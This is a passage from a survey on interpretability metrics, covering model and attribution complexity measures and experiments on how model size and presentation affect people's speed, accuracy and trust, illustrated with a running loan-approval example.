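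$$f(x)=f_0+\sum_{j=1}^{p}f_j(x_j)+\text{IA}(x)$$

$f_0$ is the average prediction. Each $f_j$ is a main effect, which is how the prediction changes on average with feature $j$ alone. $\text{IA}(x)$ contains the interactions, where the effect of one feature depends on the value of another. The textbook chapter *Functional Decomposition* splits the interactions into a separate part for every combination of features.

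The first measure is the number of features the model uses. A program takes some inputs, replaces one feature's value with a value from another input, and checks whether any prediction changes. If a prediction changes, the model uses that feature. This test can miss features that rarely affect predictions. When Molnar and colleagues tried it on small decision trees, the count was off by an average of 0.28 features with ten sampled inputs and exactly right with 500.

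The second measure is interaction strength, the share of the variation in predictions that the main effects fail to reproduce:

$$\text{IAS}=\frac{\sum_i\bigl(f(x_i)-f_0-\sum_j f_j(x_{ij})\bigr)^2}{\sum_i\bigl(f(x_i)-f_0\bigr)^2}$$

Interaction strength is one minus the R-squared of a surrogate that consists only of the main effects, so it measures complexity by how badly a simple surrogate fits. In the lending example, having any one of the four facts raises the approval rate from 2 in 8 to 5 in 8. Together, these main effects explain 57% of the variation in the model's decisions, so the interaction strength is 0.43 for every notation in the table above. The surrogate "approve anyone with a steady income and low debt" scores 0.33 and uses two features instead of four, so it is simpler on both measures. Like fidelity, interaction strength depends on the mix of applicants.

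The third measure, main effect complexity, describes the shape of the main effects. A program approximates each one with straight-line segments until R-squared is at least 0.95, then counts the coefficients it needed. A straight line scores 1. The model's score is the average across features, with more weight on those with larger effects.

Molnar and colleagues searched for models that predicted white wine quality, on a scale from 0 to 10, while keeping all three measures low. They found 27, each with a different balance between accuracy and simplicity. The table shows four. Boosted trees add up the outputs of many small trees, and a support vector machine is a flexible model that most people would call a black box.

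| Model | Average error | Features used | Main effect complexity | Interaction strength |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boosted trees, depth up to 8 | 0.41 | 11 | 4.2 | 0.64 |
| Boosted trees, depth up to 3 | 0.52 | 11 | 4.5 | 0.20 |
| Support vector machine | 0.58 | 11 | 1.0 | 0.00 |
| Single decision tree | 0.59 | 4 | 2.0 | 0.20 |

The support vector machine and the single tree were almost equally accurate. The tree used fewer features, but the support vector machine behaved like a sum of eleven straight lines, with no interactions. These figures don't show which of the two a wine merchant would find easier to understand.

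Ignoring notation can also make a simple model look complex. On a dataset about abalone, a kind of shellfish, a decision tree of depth two that used a single feature had a main effect complexity of 3.0. A random forest, which averages the predictions of many trees, used all eight features and scored 1.7. The small tree is easy to draw, but it scored higher because its predictions rise in steps, and describing steps takes more coefficients than describing a nearly straight line. Molnar and colleagues acknowledge that their measures ignore whether a model can be represented as a tree and can be large for short trees.

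*Multi-Objective Optimization of Performance and Interpretability of Tabular Supervised Machine Learning Models* (2023) uses similar measures but counts interactions instead of measuring their strength. It also counts non-monotone features, which raise the output in some ranges or cases and lower it in others. The lender's model has none, since an additional fact in an applicant's favour never leads to a refusal. Counting non-monotone features from outputs alone is unreliable, because a program might never sample the inputs where the direction reverses. The study so takes the count from the model's training settings, which works only for kinds of model that can be forced to be monotone.

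### Comparing different families of models

A tree with seven leaves can't be ranked against a linear model with three coefficients by comparing the two counts. A leaf is an outcome at the end of a path, while a coefficient is a number to multiply by, and there is no way to convert one count into the other. Billa, Orlandi and colleagues (2026) faced this problem in *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope*, when they tested nine regression methods and seven classification methods on 216 datasets. All of the methods are usually considered interpretable, but they included trees, linear models, sums of curves, formulas found by automatic search, and nearest-neighbour methods, which predict from the most similar past cases and have neither coefficients nor leaves to count.

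Billa and colleagues concluded that they could not compare interpretability across these families, so they ranked the methods mainly by how well they predicted. They compared simplicity only within a family, counting non-zero coefficients for linear models and total nodes for trees. They also limited ordinary decision trees to a depth of six, because deeper trees would typically have hundreds or thousands of nodes. A full tree of depth six has 64 leaves and 127 nodes. The researchers describe their counts as bounds on the mental effort needed to understand a model, but they did not test this with human participants.

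Comparing sizes is more meaningful within a family of models, because the parts are of the same kind. If two trees predict loan defaults from the same features, the one with 15 nodes gives a reader less to go through than the one with 127. The notation can still mislead, as it does for the seven-leaf and eight-leaf trees that describe the same lender.

*Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity* (2020) compares families of models by how hard it is for a computer to answer questions about them, such as what small change would reverse a decision, rather than by counting parts. Under standard assumptions in computer science, these questions are strictly easier for free binary decision diagrams, which are flowcharts like the one in the table above in which no path tests the same feature twice, than for neural networks. This supports the common belief that such flowcharts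 are more interpretable. However, the standard categories of difficulty could not separate shallow networks from deep ones, and the paper does not present its definition of interpretability as the right one. A person may also be unable to answer a question that a computer answers quickly, for example when the flowchart has a million tests.

### Tree depth and the difficulty of a rule

Depth can be misleading even when all the models are trees, as Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026) showed in *How to Train Your Model Organism*, with AI agents as the readers. Here, a model organism is a language model that researchers have trained to have a particular behaviour so that they can test whether interpretability tools reveal it. Wang and colleagues used 80 such models from an earlier collection. Each one recommended for or against buying a car according to a hidden decision tree, with 20 models at each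 tree depth from one to four.

They tested nine ways of recovering the hidden rule. In eight of them, an AI agent saw ten of the model's recommendations, usually with output from an interpretability tool, and wrote the rule in words. A second agent then used that rule to predict 90 more recommendations. The ninth was a simple program that copied the answer of the most similar example.

The models that had kept more of their general abilities during training seemed to have rules that were easier to recover. This held even for an agent that saw only the ten recommendations and so could not have benefited from the model's general abilities. Wang and colleagues found the cause in the rules themselves.

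The answers at the leaves of the hidden trees were chosen at random, so some tests led to the same answer either way. One tree of depth three was equivalent to "yes if the car is used", and all nine methods recovered it perfectly. Another tree of depth three depended on the brand, the number of seats and the price, and the methods' average accuracy on it was 0.63.

Wang and colleagues call this underlying difficulty effective complexity. They estimated it by finding the most accurate rule that uses only one field, such as price or condition. The more accurate this one-field rule is, the simpler the hidden rule.

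| Depth of the hidden tree | Average accuracy of the best one-field rule | Trees that one field reproduces exactly |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.000 | 20 of 20 |
| 2 | 0.828 | 10 of 20 |
| 3 | 0.803 | 2 of 20 |
| 4 | 0.705 | 0 of 20 |

Deeper trees were harder on average, but half of the trees of depth two were really one-field rules, and average difficulty barely changed between depths two and three. Among trees of the same depth, the accuracy of the best one-field rule correlated at 0.46 to 0.78 with how well each method recovered the rule. Once Wang and colleagues controlled for this accuracy, the apparent link between recovery and the models' general abilities disappeared. That link arose because simpler rules were easier to recover and also did less damage to the model during training. A researcher who controlled only for depth could have concluded that capable models are easier to interpret.

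The best one-field rule for the lender checks only one of the four facts, such as a steady income, and approves anyone who has it. It is right for 11 of the 16 kinds of applicant (69%), close to the average for the trees of depth four.

The estimate is crude, as Wang and colleagues acknowledge, because one field can approximate two rules equally well even if one is much more complicated than the other. Part of the correlation may also come from unbalanced answers. If a hidden tree's answer is "no" for 90% of cars, a one-field rule can easily reach 90% accuracy, and so can an agent that has understood nothing and always predicts "no". The readers were also AI agents, so the experiment does not show that people would find the same rules hard.

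### Counting the features in an attribution

The simplest measure of an attribution's complexity is the number of features with nonzero scores. Many attribution methods give tiny scores to features that hardly matter, so some researchers count only scores above a threshold. Saifullah and colleagues, for example, report the share of features that score above their threshold. Users may see even fewer features. Stradiotti, Teso and colleagues (2025), in *Knowing What You Cannot Explain*, suggest showing reviewers only the few top-ranked features when there are many, to reduce mental effort. The count then depends on a display setting, so a low count does not mean that the model's decision was simple.

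Other measures take account of how the scores are distributed. They are easiest to see with Shapley values, a method from game theory for dividing a result fairly among the players who produced it. The attribution method SHAP is based on them. The Shapley value of feature $j$ is

$$\phi_j=\sum_{S\subseteq F\setminus\{j\}}\frac{|S|!\,(p-|S|-1)!}{p!}\,\bigl[v(S\cup\{j\})-v(S)\bigr]$$

where $F$ is the set of all $p$ features and $v(S)$ is the model's output when only the features in $S$ are known or present. In words, the features arrive one at a time, and each receives credit for the change in output when it arrives. The Shapley value is a feature's average credit over all possible orders of arrival.

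To compute Shapley values for the applicant with all four facts in their favour, we add the facts one at a time and count absent facts as "no". In the order A, B, C, D, the decision switches to approval when B is added, so B gets all the credit. In the order A, C, D, B, the credit goes to D. Each fact completes the first pair in 6 of the 24 orders, so each has a Shapley value of 0.25.

Entropy measures how evenly the credit is spread. Pereira, Vitorino and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Local Explainability Metrics for Machine Learning Models on Tabular Data*, used it to compare attributions on 32 datasets. The researcher first converts each score into a share of the total, and then computes

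$$H=-\sum_{j=1}^{p}P_j\ln P_j,\qquad P_j=\frac{|\phi_j|}{\sum_k|\phi_k|}$$

Features with a share of zero add nothing to the entropy. Entropy is 0 when one feature has all the credit and $\ln p$ when all $p$ features share it equally, so lower values mean a simpler explanation. The four Shapley values of 0.25 have an entropy of $\ln 4$, or 1.39, which is the highest possible for four features.

An explanation that names only a steady income and low debt, with a score of 0.5 each, has an entropy of $\ln 2$, or 0.69. It looks simpler, but it omits the applicant's home and long credit history, which are together a second sufficient reason for the approval. An applicant who read it might turn down a useful new loan for fear of losing their approval, even though the extra debt would have made no difference. An explanation that gave one randomly chosen fact a score of 1 would have an entropy of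 0 and look simpler still. Entropy favors explanations that leave things out, whether or not those things matter, so it is of little use unless the researcher also reports fidelity.

The Gini index is best known as a measure of income inequality, and researchers apply it to attributions in the same way. With the scores' sizes sorted from smallest to largest, so that $|\phi|_{(1)}$ is the smallest, it is

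$$G=\frac{\sum_{i=1}^{p}(2i-p-1)\,|\phi|_{(i)}}{p\sum_{i=1}^{p}|\phi|_{(i)}}$$

It is 0 when all the scores are equal and $1-1/p$ when one feature has all the credit, so here higher values mean a simpler explanation. The table compares the measures on three attributions for the applicant with all four facts. The third attribution is invented to show how the measures can disagree.

| Scores for A, B, C, D | Non-zero scores | Scores above 0.1 | Entropy (lower is simpler) | Gini index (higher is simpler) |
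|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25 | 4 | 4 | 1.39 | 0 |
| 0.50, 0.50, 0, 0 | 2 | 2 | 0.69 | 0.50 |
| 0.79, 0.07, 0.07, 0.07 | 4 | 1 | 0.74 | 0.54 |

The second attribution is the simplest by entropy and by the number of non-zero scores, but the third is simplest by the Gini index and by the number of scores above 0.1. Both rankings are valid, but they rest on different assumptions about whether three small scores burden the reader or can be ignored.

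The measures also respond differently to irrelevant inputs. Suppose the lender's form had four more questions that the model ignored, such as the applicant's favourite colour. The Shapley values of the original four facts would stay at 0.25 and the new ones would be zero. The entropy would still be $\ln 4$, but the Gini index would rise from 0 to 0.5, as if the explanation had become simpler. Entropy has a related problem when researchers compare datasets, because its maximum grows with the number of features. Pereira and colleagues used datasets with between 4 and 1,776 features, so the maximum ranged from 1.39 to 7.48. A score of 1.39 therefore indicates the most complex explanation possible for the smallest dataset, but a very simple one for the largest.

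What counts as one feature is a choice. If the lender grouped income and debt as "ability to pay", and home ownership and credit history as "track record", each group would have a score of 0.5 and the entropy would fall from $\ln 4$ to $\ln 2$. Saifullah and colleagues compute all their complexity measures over groups of features, because the document-reading models they study take in too many pixels and word fragments to count individually. A paper that reports an entropy without saying how it grouped the features therefore omits something that affects the score.

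### Effective complexity of an attribution

Nguyen and Rodríguez Martínez (2020), in *On quantitative aspects of model interpretability*, wanted a measure that ignores features with only a negligible influence. They also used the name "effective complexity", but for a different quantity from the one that Wang and colleagues estimated. Theirs is the smallest number of top-ranked features that a researcher must hold fixed to keep the prediction nearly the same while all the other features vary:

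$$k^*=\min\Bigl\{k:\ \mathbb{E}\bigl[\ell\bigl(f(x),\,f(x_{M_k},X_{\text{rest}})\bigr)\bigr]<\varepsilon\Bigr\}$$

$M_k$ is the set of the $k$ top-ranked features, which keep their values from the input $x$. $X_{\text{rest}}$ stands for the other features, whose values vary at random. The loss $\ell$ measures how far the new prediction is from the original, and $\varepsilon$ is the largest average loss the researcher will accept.

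For the applicant with all four facts, suppose the loss is 1 when the decision changes and 0 otherwise, and each varying fact is "yes" half the time. If an attribution ranks the facts A, B, C, D, holding only A fixed leads to refusal in 37.5% of cases. Holding A and B fixed always leads to approval, so the effective complexity is 2 for a small tolerance. If the ranking is A, C, B, D, holding A and C fixed still leads to refusal in 25% of cases. Adding B, the next fact in the ranking, guarantees approval, so the effective complexity is 3. The Shapley values of the four facts are tied, so a program that breaks ties arbitrarily could report either number. With a tolerance of 0.4, both rankings would have an effective complexity of 1.

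Nguyen and Rodríguez Martínez argue that a low score makes an explanation broad as well as simple, because it covers every case that shares the few fixed values. This is true in the example, where "steady income and low debt" explains the approval of all four kinds of applicant who have both. The measure is also harder to game than entropy, since leaving out a necessary feature raises the score. It therefore also partly measures fidelity. A high score may mean that the decision depends on many features, or that the attribution ranked them badly.

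They also measured the simplicity of the features used in an explanation, using mutual information, which is how much the simplified features reveal about the original data. They tested this measure on a decision tree that identified which of twelve copyists had written passages of a medieval Bible. Sorting each measurement of the handwriting into a few ranges made the features much simpler, reducing the information about the original data from 8.80 to 0.92, but kept most of the information about the tree's predictions, which fell only from 0.49 to 0.41. However, overwriting three randomly chosen measurements with a meaningless value also reduced the information about the original data, to 3.70, and the resulting LIME explanation of one prediction was misleading because one of the three measurements was important. They intended the measures to help choose which explanations to test on people,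 not to replace those tests.

### Counting changes in a counterfactual explanation

For a counterfactual explanation, the usual measure is the number of features that differ between the original input $x$ and the changed version $x'$:

$$\|x-x'\|_0=\sum_{j=1}^{p}\mathbf{1}[x_j\neq x'_j]$$

The refused applicant with a steady income and a home needs only one change to be approved. For the applicant with all four facts, the smallest change that leads to a refusal removes two facts, one from each pair. There are four such counterfactuals, for example losing the steady income and the home. Each is shorter than the list of four Shapley values but mentions only half of the facts that led to the approval.

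This count gives every change the same weight, however long it would take the applicant to make. It also depends on how the lender stores its data. If the form recorded both the number of late payments and whether the applicant had ever paid late, removing one late payment recorded by mistake could change both features. The counterfactual would then count as twice as complex, even though the applicant had only one error to correct.

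## Do people work faster and more accurately with smaller models?

A count of rules or leaves is a useful measure of difficulty only if people struggle more as the count rises. Several research teams have tested this by giving people models of different sizes, asking them questions the model could answer, and recording their speed and accuracy. In all of the experiments below, people took longer with more complex models, but the results differ on whether they also made more mistakes.

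### Tables, trees and written rules

According to *On Cognitive Preferences and the Plausibility of Rule-based Models* (2018), Huysmans and colleagues were among the first to test the common assumption that smaller models are easier to interpret. In 2011 they showed business students credit-scoring models as decision trees, written rules and decision tables. A decision table lists combinations of facts with the outcome for each, so that every applicant matches exactly one entry. The models came in seven sizes, according to *Visualizing Rule Sets* (2021). The students classified cases, checked whether a model agreed with a statement, and judged whether two models were equivalent.

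Piltaver, Luštrek and colleagues (2014), in *Comprehensibility of Classification Trees*, summarise the results, which show that the students were slower, less accurate and less confident with larger models. Of the formats tested, the students did best on all three measures with tables. None of them had used any of the formats before, so the results describe beginners.

### The part of a tree that a question needs

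Two years later, Piltaver, Luštrek and colleagues (2016), in *What makes classification trees comprehensible?*, looked for the properties that make a decision tree hard to use. Their trees had between 3 and 11 leaves and sorted animals into classes such as mammals and fish, which takes only basic knowledge of biology. The participants were 69 researchers, staff and students in computing, of whom 52 completed all 98 questions. Four kinds of question had right and wrong answers:

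| Task | What people had to do | Mean time | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classify | Find an animal's class | 17.8 s | 97.6% |
| Explain | Say which facts would have to change to reach another class | 27.3 s | 87.7% |
| Validate | Check whether the tree agrees with a statement | 15.9 s | 96.0% |
| Discover | Find an unusual property, such as a bird that can't fly | 25.9 s | 72.8% |

Question depth had the strongest influence on answering time. Piltaver and colleagues define it as the depth of the deepest leaf a person has to reach to answer the question. In the lender's tree, it is two for an applicant with a steady income and low debt, and four for an applicant with a steady income, high debt and a home.

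On the classification task, people took significantly longer to answer deeper questions in 13 of 18 comparisons. More leaves also slowed people down, but the effect was weaker and disappeared for trivial questions. The effects of depth and leaf count were closer in size for validation and discovery, where people had to read more of the tree. On the explanation task, deeper questions took longer partly because they required more mouse clicks.

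Participants also rated the difficulty of 11 whole trees without having a particular question to answer. The average rating correlated at 0.97 with the number of leaves and at 0.57 with the depth of the tree. Leaf count can therefore be a better guide to how hard a tree looks than to how long one answer takes.

Piltaver and colleagues proposed a measure that takes account of both the size of the tree and the paths through it:

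$$c=\sum_{\ell}w_\ell\sum_{i\in\text{path}(\ell)}b_i$$

Here $b_i$ is the number of branches at test $i$ on the way to leaf $\ell$, and $w_\ell$ is a weight for that leaf. If the weight is the share of cases that end at the leaf, $c$ is the average number of branches a reader meets on the way to an answer. Every test in the lender's tree has two branches and applicants need 2.625 tests on average, so $c$ is 5.25. This version correlated with the ratings at 0.94, slightly less than the plain leaf count did. Its advantage is that $c$ is lower for trees that deal with common cases near the top, which can save readers time without removing any leaves.

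Tree size had little effect on accuracy. Classification was so easy that Piltaver and colleagues attributed the few mistakes to chance. On the other tasks, people answered fewer of the deeper questions correctly, but the differences were not statistically significant. The researchers warn against applying their results to trees much larger than the ones they tested.

### Working through a model by hand

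Slack and colleagues' operation count also measures the work needed for one prediction rather than the size of the whole model. In their 2019 experiment, participants worked out a model's output for an invented input, then said what the output would be after a small change to it. For a decision tree, they could follow a drawing. For a logistic regression, they multiplied each input by its coefficient, wrote the products in boxes, added them up and put the total into a final formula. The neural networks used the same layout for every unit, with one page per layer.

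People took longer and gave fewer correct answers as the number of operations rose. Slack and colleagues concluded that participants had reached their limit with the largest neural networks, which were tiny compared with networks in real use.

Accuracy should fall when an answer depends on many calculations. If a person had a 1% chance of a slip at each operation, and any slip made the answer wrong, they would be right 84% of the time after 17 operations and 72% of the time after 32. Real slips spoil fewer answers than this, because the models gave yes/no answers and a small arithmetical error often leaves such an answer unchanged.

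The experiment is weaker evidence about the effect of the number of operations itself. People traced lines on a drawing for the trees but did arithmetic with negative decimals for the other models, so some of the link between operations and mistakes may come from the kind of work rather than the amount. An experiment that varies the size of one kind of model avoids this problem.

### Rules about aliens

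Lage, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *Human Evaluation of Models Built for Interpretability*, ran six such experiments, all using sets of written rules. They wanted to find out which kinds of complexity slow people down most, so that developers would know what to penalise when training a model.

The rules described invented aliens, so nobody could answer from prior knowledge. In three experiments, the rules gave the foods that an alien would enjoy in different settings. Under one rule, an alien would enjoy dairy or vegetables if it was calm, or if it was grumpy in the rain. In the other three experiments, the rules matched medicines to symptoms. A dictionary on the screen listed the foods or medicines in each category, and every question involved a new alien.

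Participants answered three kinds of question, always with the rules in view. For forward simulation, they chose a food or drug that suited the alien. For verification, they checked whether a suggested food or drug agreed with the rules. For counterfactual questions, they said whether that answer would change if one fact about the alien were different.

The experiments varied three kinds of complexity, each tested once with food and once with medicine:

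- **Size.** The rules had 2, 5 or 10 lines, and each line's output listed 2 or 5 terms, such as "dairy" and "vegetables".
- **Cognitive chunks.** The rules contained 1, 3 or 5 chunks.
- **Repetition.** The facts about the alien appeared between 2 and 5 times in the rules.

A cognitive chunk is a group of conditions that a reader can hold in mind as one concept. The idea goes back to the psychologist George Miller, who argued in 1956 that people can hold about seven items in working memory, and that a meaningful group can count as one item. The letters CIAFBINSA, for example, are easier to remember as CIA, FBI and NSA. In the lender's rule, "a steady income and low debt" could be a chunk. An explicit version of the rule would define this chunk as "ability to pay" and then use the name, while an implicit version would write out both conditions wherever they were needed. Lage and colleagues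 expected people to work faster with explicit names.

The researchers recruited 150 people for each experiment through Amazon Mechanical Turk, 900 in total, and analysed the answers of 367. The table shows how each change affected response time on questions that people answered correctly. Asterisks mark the effects that remained significant after a strict correction for the number of tests.

| Change to the rules | Medicine | Food |
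|---|---|---|
| One more line | +1.2 s* | +1.0 s |
| One more output term per line | +2.4 s* | +1.6 s |
| One more cognitive chunk | +6.0 s* | +5.9 s* |
| Chunks implicit instead of explicit | −13.0 s* | −7.9 s* |
| One more repetition of the relevant facts | +1.9 s | +0.9 s |

(The paper's text places the significant effects of lines and terms in the food experiment, but its published p-values place them in the medicine experiment.)

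Each new chunk added about six seconds and each extra line about one. Going from one chunk to five therefore slowed people down by around 24 seconds, while going from two lines to ten slowed them down by 8 or 9.

Participants had to work out every chunk to reach the answer, because the researchers designed the questions to prevent skimming, but they could skip a line as soon as they saw that it didn't apply. The result therefore doesn't show that a concept is inherently six times as demanding as a line. As with question depth in decision trees, people spent their time mainly on the parts they had to use. Someone checking an applicant against the lender's rules would likewise spend little time on a rule they could quickly see didn't apply.

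A simple count of conditions would miss this difference. Adding a two-condition chunk increases the count about as much as adding a short line, but people took several times as long to deal with the chunk.

The finding on repetition is less certain, and the experiments don't show that repetition is harmless. Lage and colleagues conclude that it matters relatively little, and suggest that developers worry less about overlap between rules, which some training methods penalise. But in the medicine experiment, each extra repetition added an estimated 1.9 seconds, more than each extra line did. The estimate was too imprecise to be statistically significant. Repetition also varied only from 2 to 5, whereas the number of lines varied from 2 to 10, so an effect of lines was easier to detect.

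Explicit names slowed people down by 8 to 13 seconds, although the researchers had expected them to speed people up. The lender's rule shows a possible reason. "Approve anyone with ability to pay or a track record" has two conditions instead of four, but each needs a definition with two more conditions, so the reader has to move between six conditions on three lines. Lage and colleagues suggest that the definitions may have made the rules harder to scan, or that people prefer to settle a question within one long line. They also note that names might help when a concept is familiar or the rules use it many times. In these experiments, each concept was new to people and its name appeared only twice.

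Members of the same team had seen much the same pattern a year earlier. In *How do Humans Understand Explanations from Machine Learning Systems?*, Narayanan, Chen and colleagues (2018) asked only verification questions. Extra lines and new concepts slowed people down much more than repetition did, and people coped better with one complicated line than with several simple ones. The agreement makes the pattern more credible, but this was not an independent replication, because the two studies used the same aliens and most of the same design.

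### Why accuracy hardly changed

None of the three kinds of complexity had a significant effect on accuracy in the experiments by Lage and colleagues. Their choice of participants is one likely reason. Everyone began with three practice questions and, if they made a mistake, received three more. The researchers excluded anyone who didn't answer every question in at least one set correctly, which removed more than half of the people they had recruited. Those who remained could already handle logical rules, so the results don't show how the others would have done with ten lines.

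The instructions probably mattered as well. Lage and colleagues told participants to put accuracy first and speed second, and set no time limit. A careful person can therefore spend more time on a longer list of rules instead of making more mistakes. *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation* (2019), a longer account of the same research, describes pilot studies in which asking people to hurry made them much less accurate. Lage and colleagues expect complexity to reduce accuracy under a time limit, although their main experiments did not test this. A loan officer with a minute for each file may make mistakes with rules that the participants handled correctly.

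A modest effect is also possible, despite the lack of a significant one. In both domains, the estimates suggest that people were less accurate when each line listed more output terms. By these estimates, someone who answers 90% of questions correctly with two terms per line would answer about 86% correctly with five. In the medicine experiment, this effect would have been significant if it had been the only one tested (p = 0.011), but it was not significant after correcting for dozens of tests.

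People also made few mistakes with any of the loan and fraud models in the 2026 study by Lumadjeng and colleagues, but each question concerned a single condition, which takes much less work than running a whole model. The larger drops in accuracy occurred among beginners in the study by Huysmans and colleagues, and on long calculations in the study by Slack and colleagues.

### The claimed limit of 50

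In *TT-SPARSE*, Soegeng, Modi and Peyrin (2026) treat a complexity of 50 as the limit of what people can understand. They built a neural network that can be converted exactly into logical rules, and measured the complexity of the result as the total number of conditions. They write in their introduction that studies suggest rule sets "exceeding a complexity of 50 become functionally unintelligible", citing *Human Evaluation of Models Built for Interpretability*. In a chart, they shade the region below 50 to mark what people can understand.

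Lage and colleagues neither tested nor reported a limit of 50. Their largest rule sets had ten lines with five output terms each. The number may come from multiplying ten by five, but participants were not significantly less accurate with these rule sets. Output terms are also different from the conditions that Soegeng and colleagues count. In the lender's rule, the conditions are facts such as "low debt", and the output is "approve".

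Soegeng and colleagues also write that mental effort grows non-linearly with complexity. The experiments they cite can't establish that either. Lage and colleagues fitted straight lines to their data, which estimate a constant effect for each added line or chunk and would not reveal a point where people suddenly lose track.

People must give up at some model size, since nobody could work through 5,000 rules in a reasonable time. But that size would depend on how the conditions are arranged. A set of 25 rules with two conditions each contains 50 conditions, and so does a set of five rules with ten each. If a reader can find the relevant rule quickly, they need to check only two conditions in the first set but ten in the second.

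If the limit were real, it would also count against the method it was meant to support, because most of that method's rule sets would be unintelligible. In the main results of Soegeng and colleagues, the rule sets' average complexity was above 50 on 20 of the 28 datasets and about 300 on two. Without the limit, the results still show that the method often predicts better than other rule-based methods, but not which of its rule sets a person could use.

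### Format, wording, task and reader

These experiments support using size to predict effort when the format and the task stay the same. If two rule sets do the same job equally well, the one with fewer lines and concepts will probably save readers some time.

Size is a poor guide to choosing between formats. A decision table for the lender could have seven entries, one for each leaf of the tree, while the written version has two rules. A developer who compared only these counts would choose the rules, even though the students in the 2011 experiment worked faster and more accurately with tables.

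The way a tree is presented can matter as much as its size. Piltaver and colleagues asked people to compare pairs of trees on a scale from −3 to 3, where 3 meant that one was much more comprehensible than the other. On average, people rated a tree with 4 leaves 1.92 points more comprehensible than one with 10, and a tree drawn as a diagram 2.31 points more comprehensible than the same tree written as plain text. People also took longer and made more mistakes when they checked a statement that contained a negation, and this effect was larger than that of question depth or the number of leaves.

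The task can also matter more than size. In the size experiments by Lage and colleagues, people took 14 to 21 seconds longer to answer counterfactual questions than to do forward simulation with the same rules. Since each extra line added an estimated second or so, changing the task slowed people as much as adding 14 to 18 lines. People also got significantly fewer of the counterfactual questions right, whereas size did not affect accuracy.

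Readers differ in ways that counting a model's parts can't capture. In the study of animal trees, data-mining experts and students read trees of the same size, but the experts answered more accurately. On the explanation task, experts were correct 96% of the time and students 83%. On the discovery task, the figures were 89% and 64%.

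## Do people prefer simpler explanations and catch more errors with them?

People who work with a model usually have to decide whether to accept an output they can already see, and rarely need to compute it by hand. The largest set of experiments on this question did not find that a simple, readable model made good predictions easier to trust or bad ones easier to spot. People also don't always prefer the shorter explanation.

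### Apartment prices with two features or eight

Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018), in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, ran four experiments with 3,800 people from Amazon Mechanical Turk and registered their hypotheses in advance. Participants were given a model's predictions to help them estimate the sale prices of apartments in one New York neighbourhood. Everyone saw the same eight facts about each apartment, such as its size and its distance from the subway.

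The experiments varied only how the model looked. Some people saw a model that used two of the facts, and others saw one that used all eight. In each case, half of them could see the model's coefficients and half could not. The two-feature model was

$$\text{price}=350{,}000\times\text{bathrooms}+1{,}000\times\text{square feet}-260{,}000$$

The eight-feature model kept these three numbers and added terms for the other six facts. With one exception noted below, the researchers chose apartments for which both models gave the same prediction when rounded to the nearest $100,000. Any difference in behaviour therefore came from the presentation, not the quality of the advice.

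In the first experiment, 1,250 people practised on ten apartments and then worked through twelve new ones. For each new apartment, four groups guessed what the model would predict, saw its prediction, and then estimated the price themselves. A fifth group estimated the prices without a model. The last two apartments tested whether people would notice bad predictions. One was a real apartment with one bedroom and two bathrooms, which sold for $649,000. The two-feature model predicted $1.19 million and the eight-feature model $1.10 million. The other apartment was invented and had one bedroom and three bathrooms. Both models priced it at about $1.5 million, largely because they add $350,000 for every bathroom.

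The second experiment repeated the first with 750 new people and prices a tenth as high, in case New York prices had confused participants. In the third, 1,000 people estimated the prices of all the apartments before hearing about the model, and could then revise each estimate.

The table shows each difference measured in standard deviations, calculated from the published test statistics. By convention, 0.2 is a small difference and 0.8 a large one. Asterisks mark significant results.

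| Outcome | Comparison | Experiment 1 | Experiment 2 | Experiment 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guessing the model's prediction | Two visible coefficients against the other three versions | 0.88 more accurate* | 0.98 more accurate* | not measured |
| Following the model on ordinary apartments | Two visible coefficients against eight hidden ones | difference under 0.1 | difference under 0.1 | difference under 0.1 |
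| Correcting the price of the three-bathroom apartment | Visible coefficients against hidden ones | 0.19 less correction* | 0.34 less correction* | difference of 0.01 |

People were much better at guessing the model's predictions only when the model was both short and visible. Those who saw all eight coefficients did worst, even worse than people who could not see inside the model. They were 0.58 standard deviations behind the other three groups in the first experiment and 0.68 in the second. In a pilot study, people who had seen the short formula priced new apartments more like the model even before they saw its prediction, which suggests that they had learned the formula.

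None of this made people more willing to follow the model, although doing so would have helped them. On ordinary apartments, their estimates were better than those of people without a model but worse than the model's own. In the first experiment, people who saw the two-feature formula reported more confidence in the model than people who saw the eight-feature black box, by a quarter of a point on a five-point scale, but they strayed about as far from its predictions. In the second experiment, the difference in confidence was not significant.

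The third experiment used a different measure of influence, the weight of advice:

$$\text{weight of advice}=\frac{|u_2-u_1|}{|m-u_1|}$$

Here $u_1$ is a person's first estimate, $m$ is the model's prediction and $u_2$ is the revised estimate. Someone who moves from $800,000 to $900,000 after a prediction of $1 million gives the advice a weight of 0.5. The short visible model and the eight-feature black box did not differ significantly on this measure either. It also did not matter whether the researchers attributed the black box's predictions to a model or to a "human expert".

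### Mistakes that people missed

Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues had made no prediction about which version would help people correct the model's mistakes. Understanding a model could make someone better at spotting its errors or more inclined to follow it.

In the first two experiments, people who saw the coefficients corrected the price of the three-bathroom apartment less than people who didn't. The difference was modest, about $37,000 on a prediction of $1.5 million in the first experiment and about $7,000 on a prediction of about $150,000 in the second. But it went against the common expectation that transparency helps people notice errors.

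People who saw the model's coefficients estimated the true price of the two-bathroom apartment less accurately than people who didn't, though both groups deviated from the model's prediction by similar amounts. The clearer finding was that people with any version of the model did worse on this apartment than people with no model, presumably because the inflated prediction raised their estimates.

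It is less clear whether a shorter model helps people catch mistakes. The number of features had no significant effect on corrections to the three-bathroom apartment in the first experiment, but it did in the second (p = 0.045) and third (p = 0.001). These tests show that the groups differed, but not which did better. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues did not consider the effect strong and left the eight-feature model out of their last experiment. But the effect was about 0.2 standard deviations, roughly as large as that of visible coefficients in the first experiment.

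### Information overload

The harm from visible coefficients disappeared in the third experiment. One of the two reasons Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues offered is information overload, since a screen full of numbers may keep people from noticing that an apartment is odd. In the third experiment, people first saw each apartment without the model, so they had a better chance of noticing the extra bathrooms.

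The other reason is anchoring, the tendency of estimates to stay close to a number that a person has just seen. In the first two experiments, people could still see their guess of the model's prediction when they gave their final estimate. Those who knew the short formula could work out that the model would price the three-bathroom apartment very high, so the guess they saw was high. People with the black box had guessed lower, apparently because they assumed the model would allow for the strange layout. In the third experiment, each person saw their own first estimate instead.

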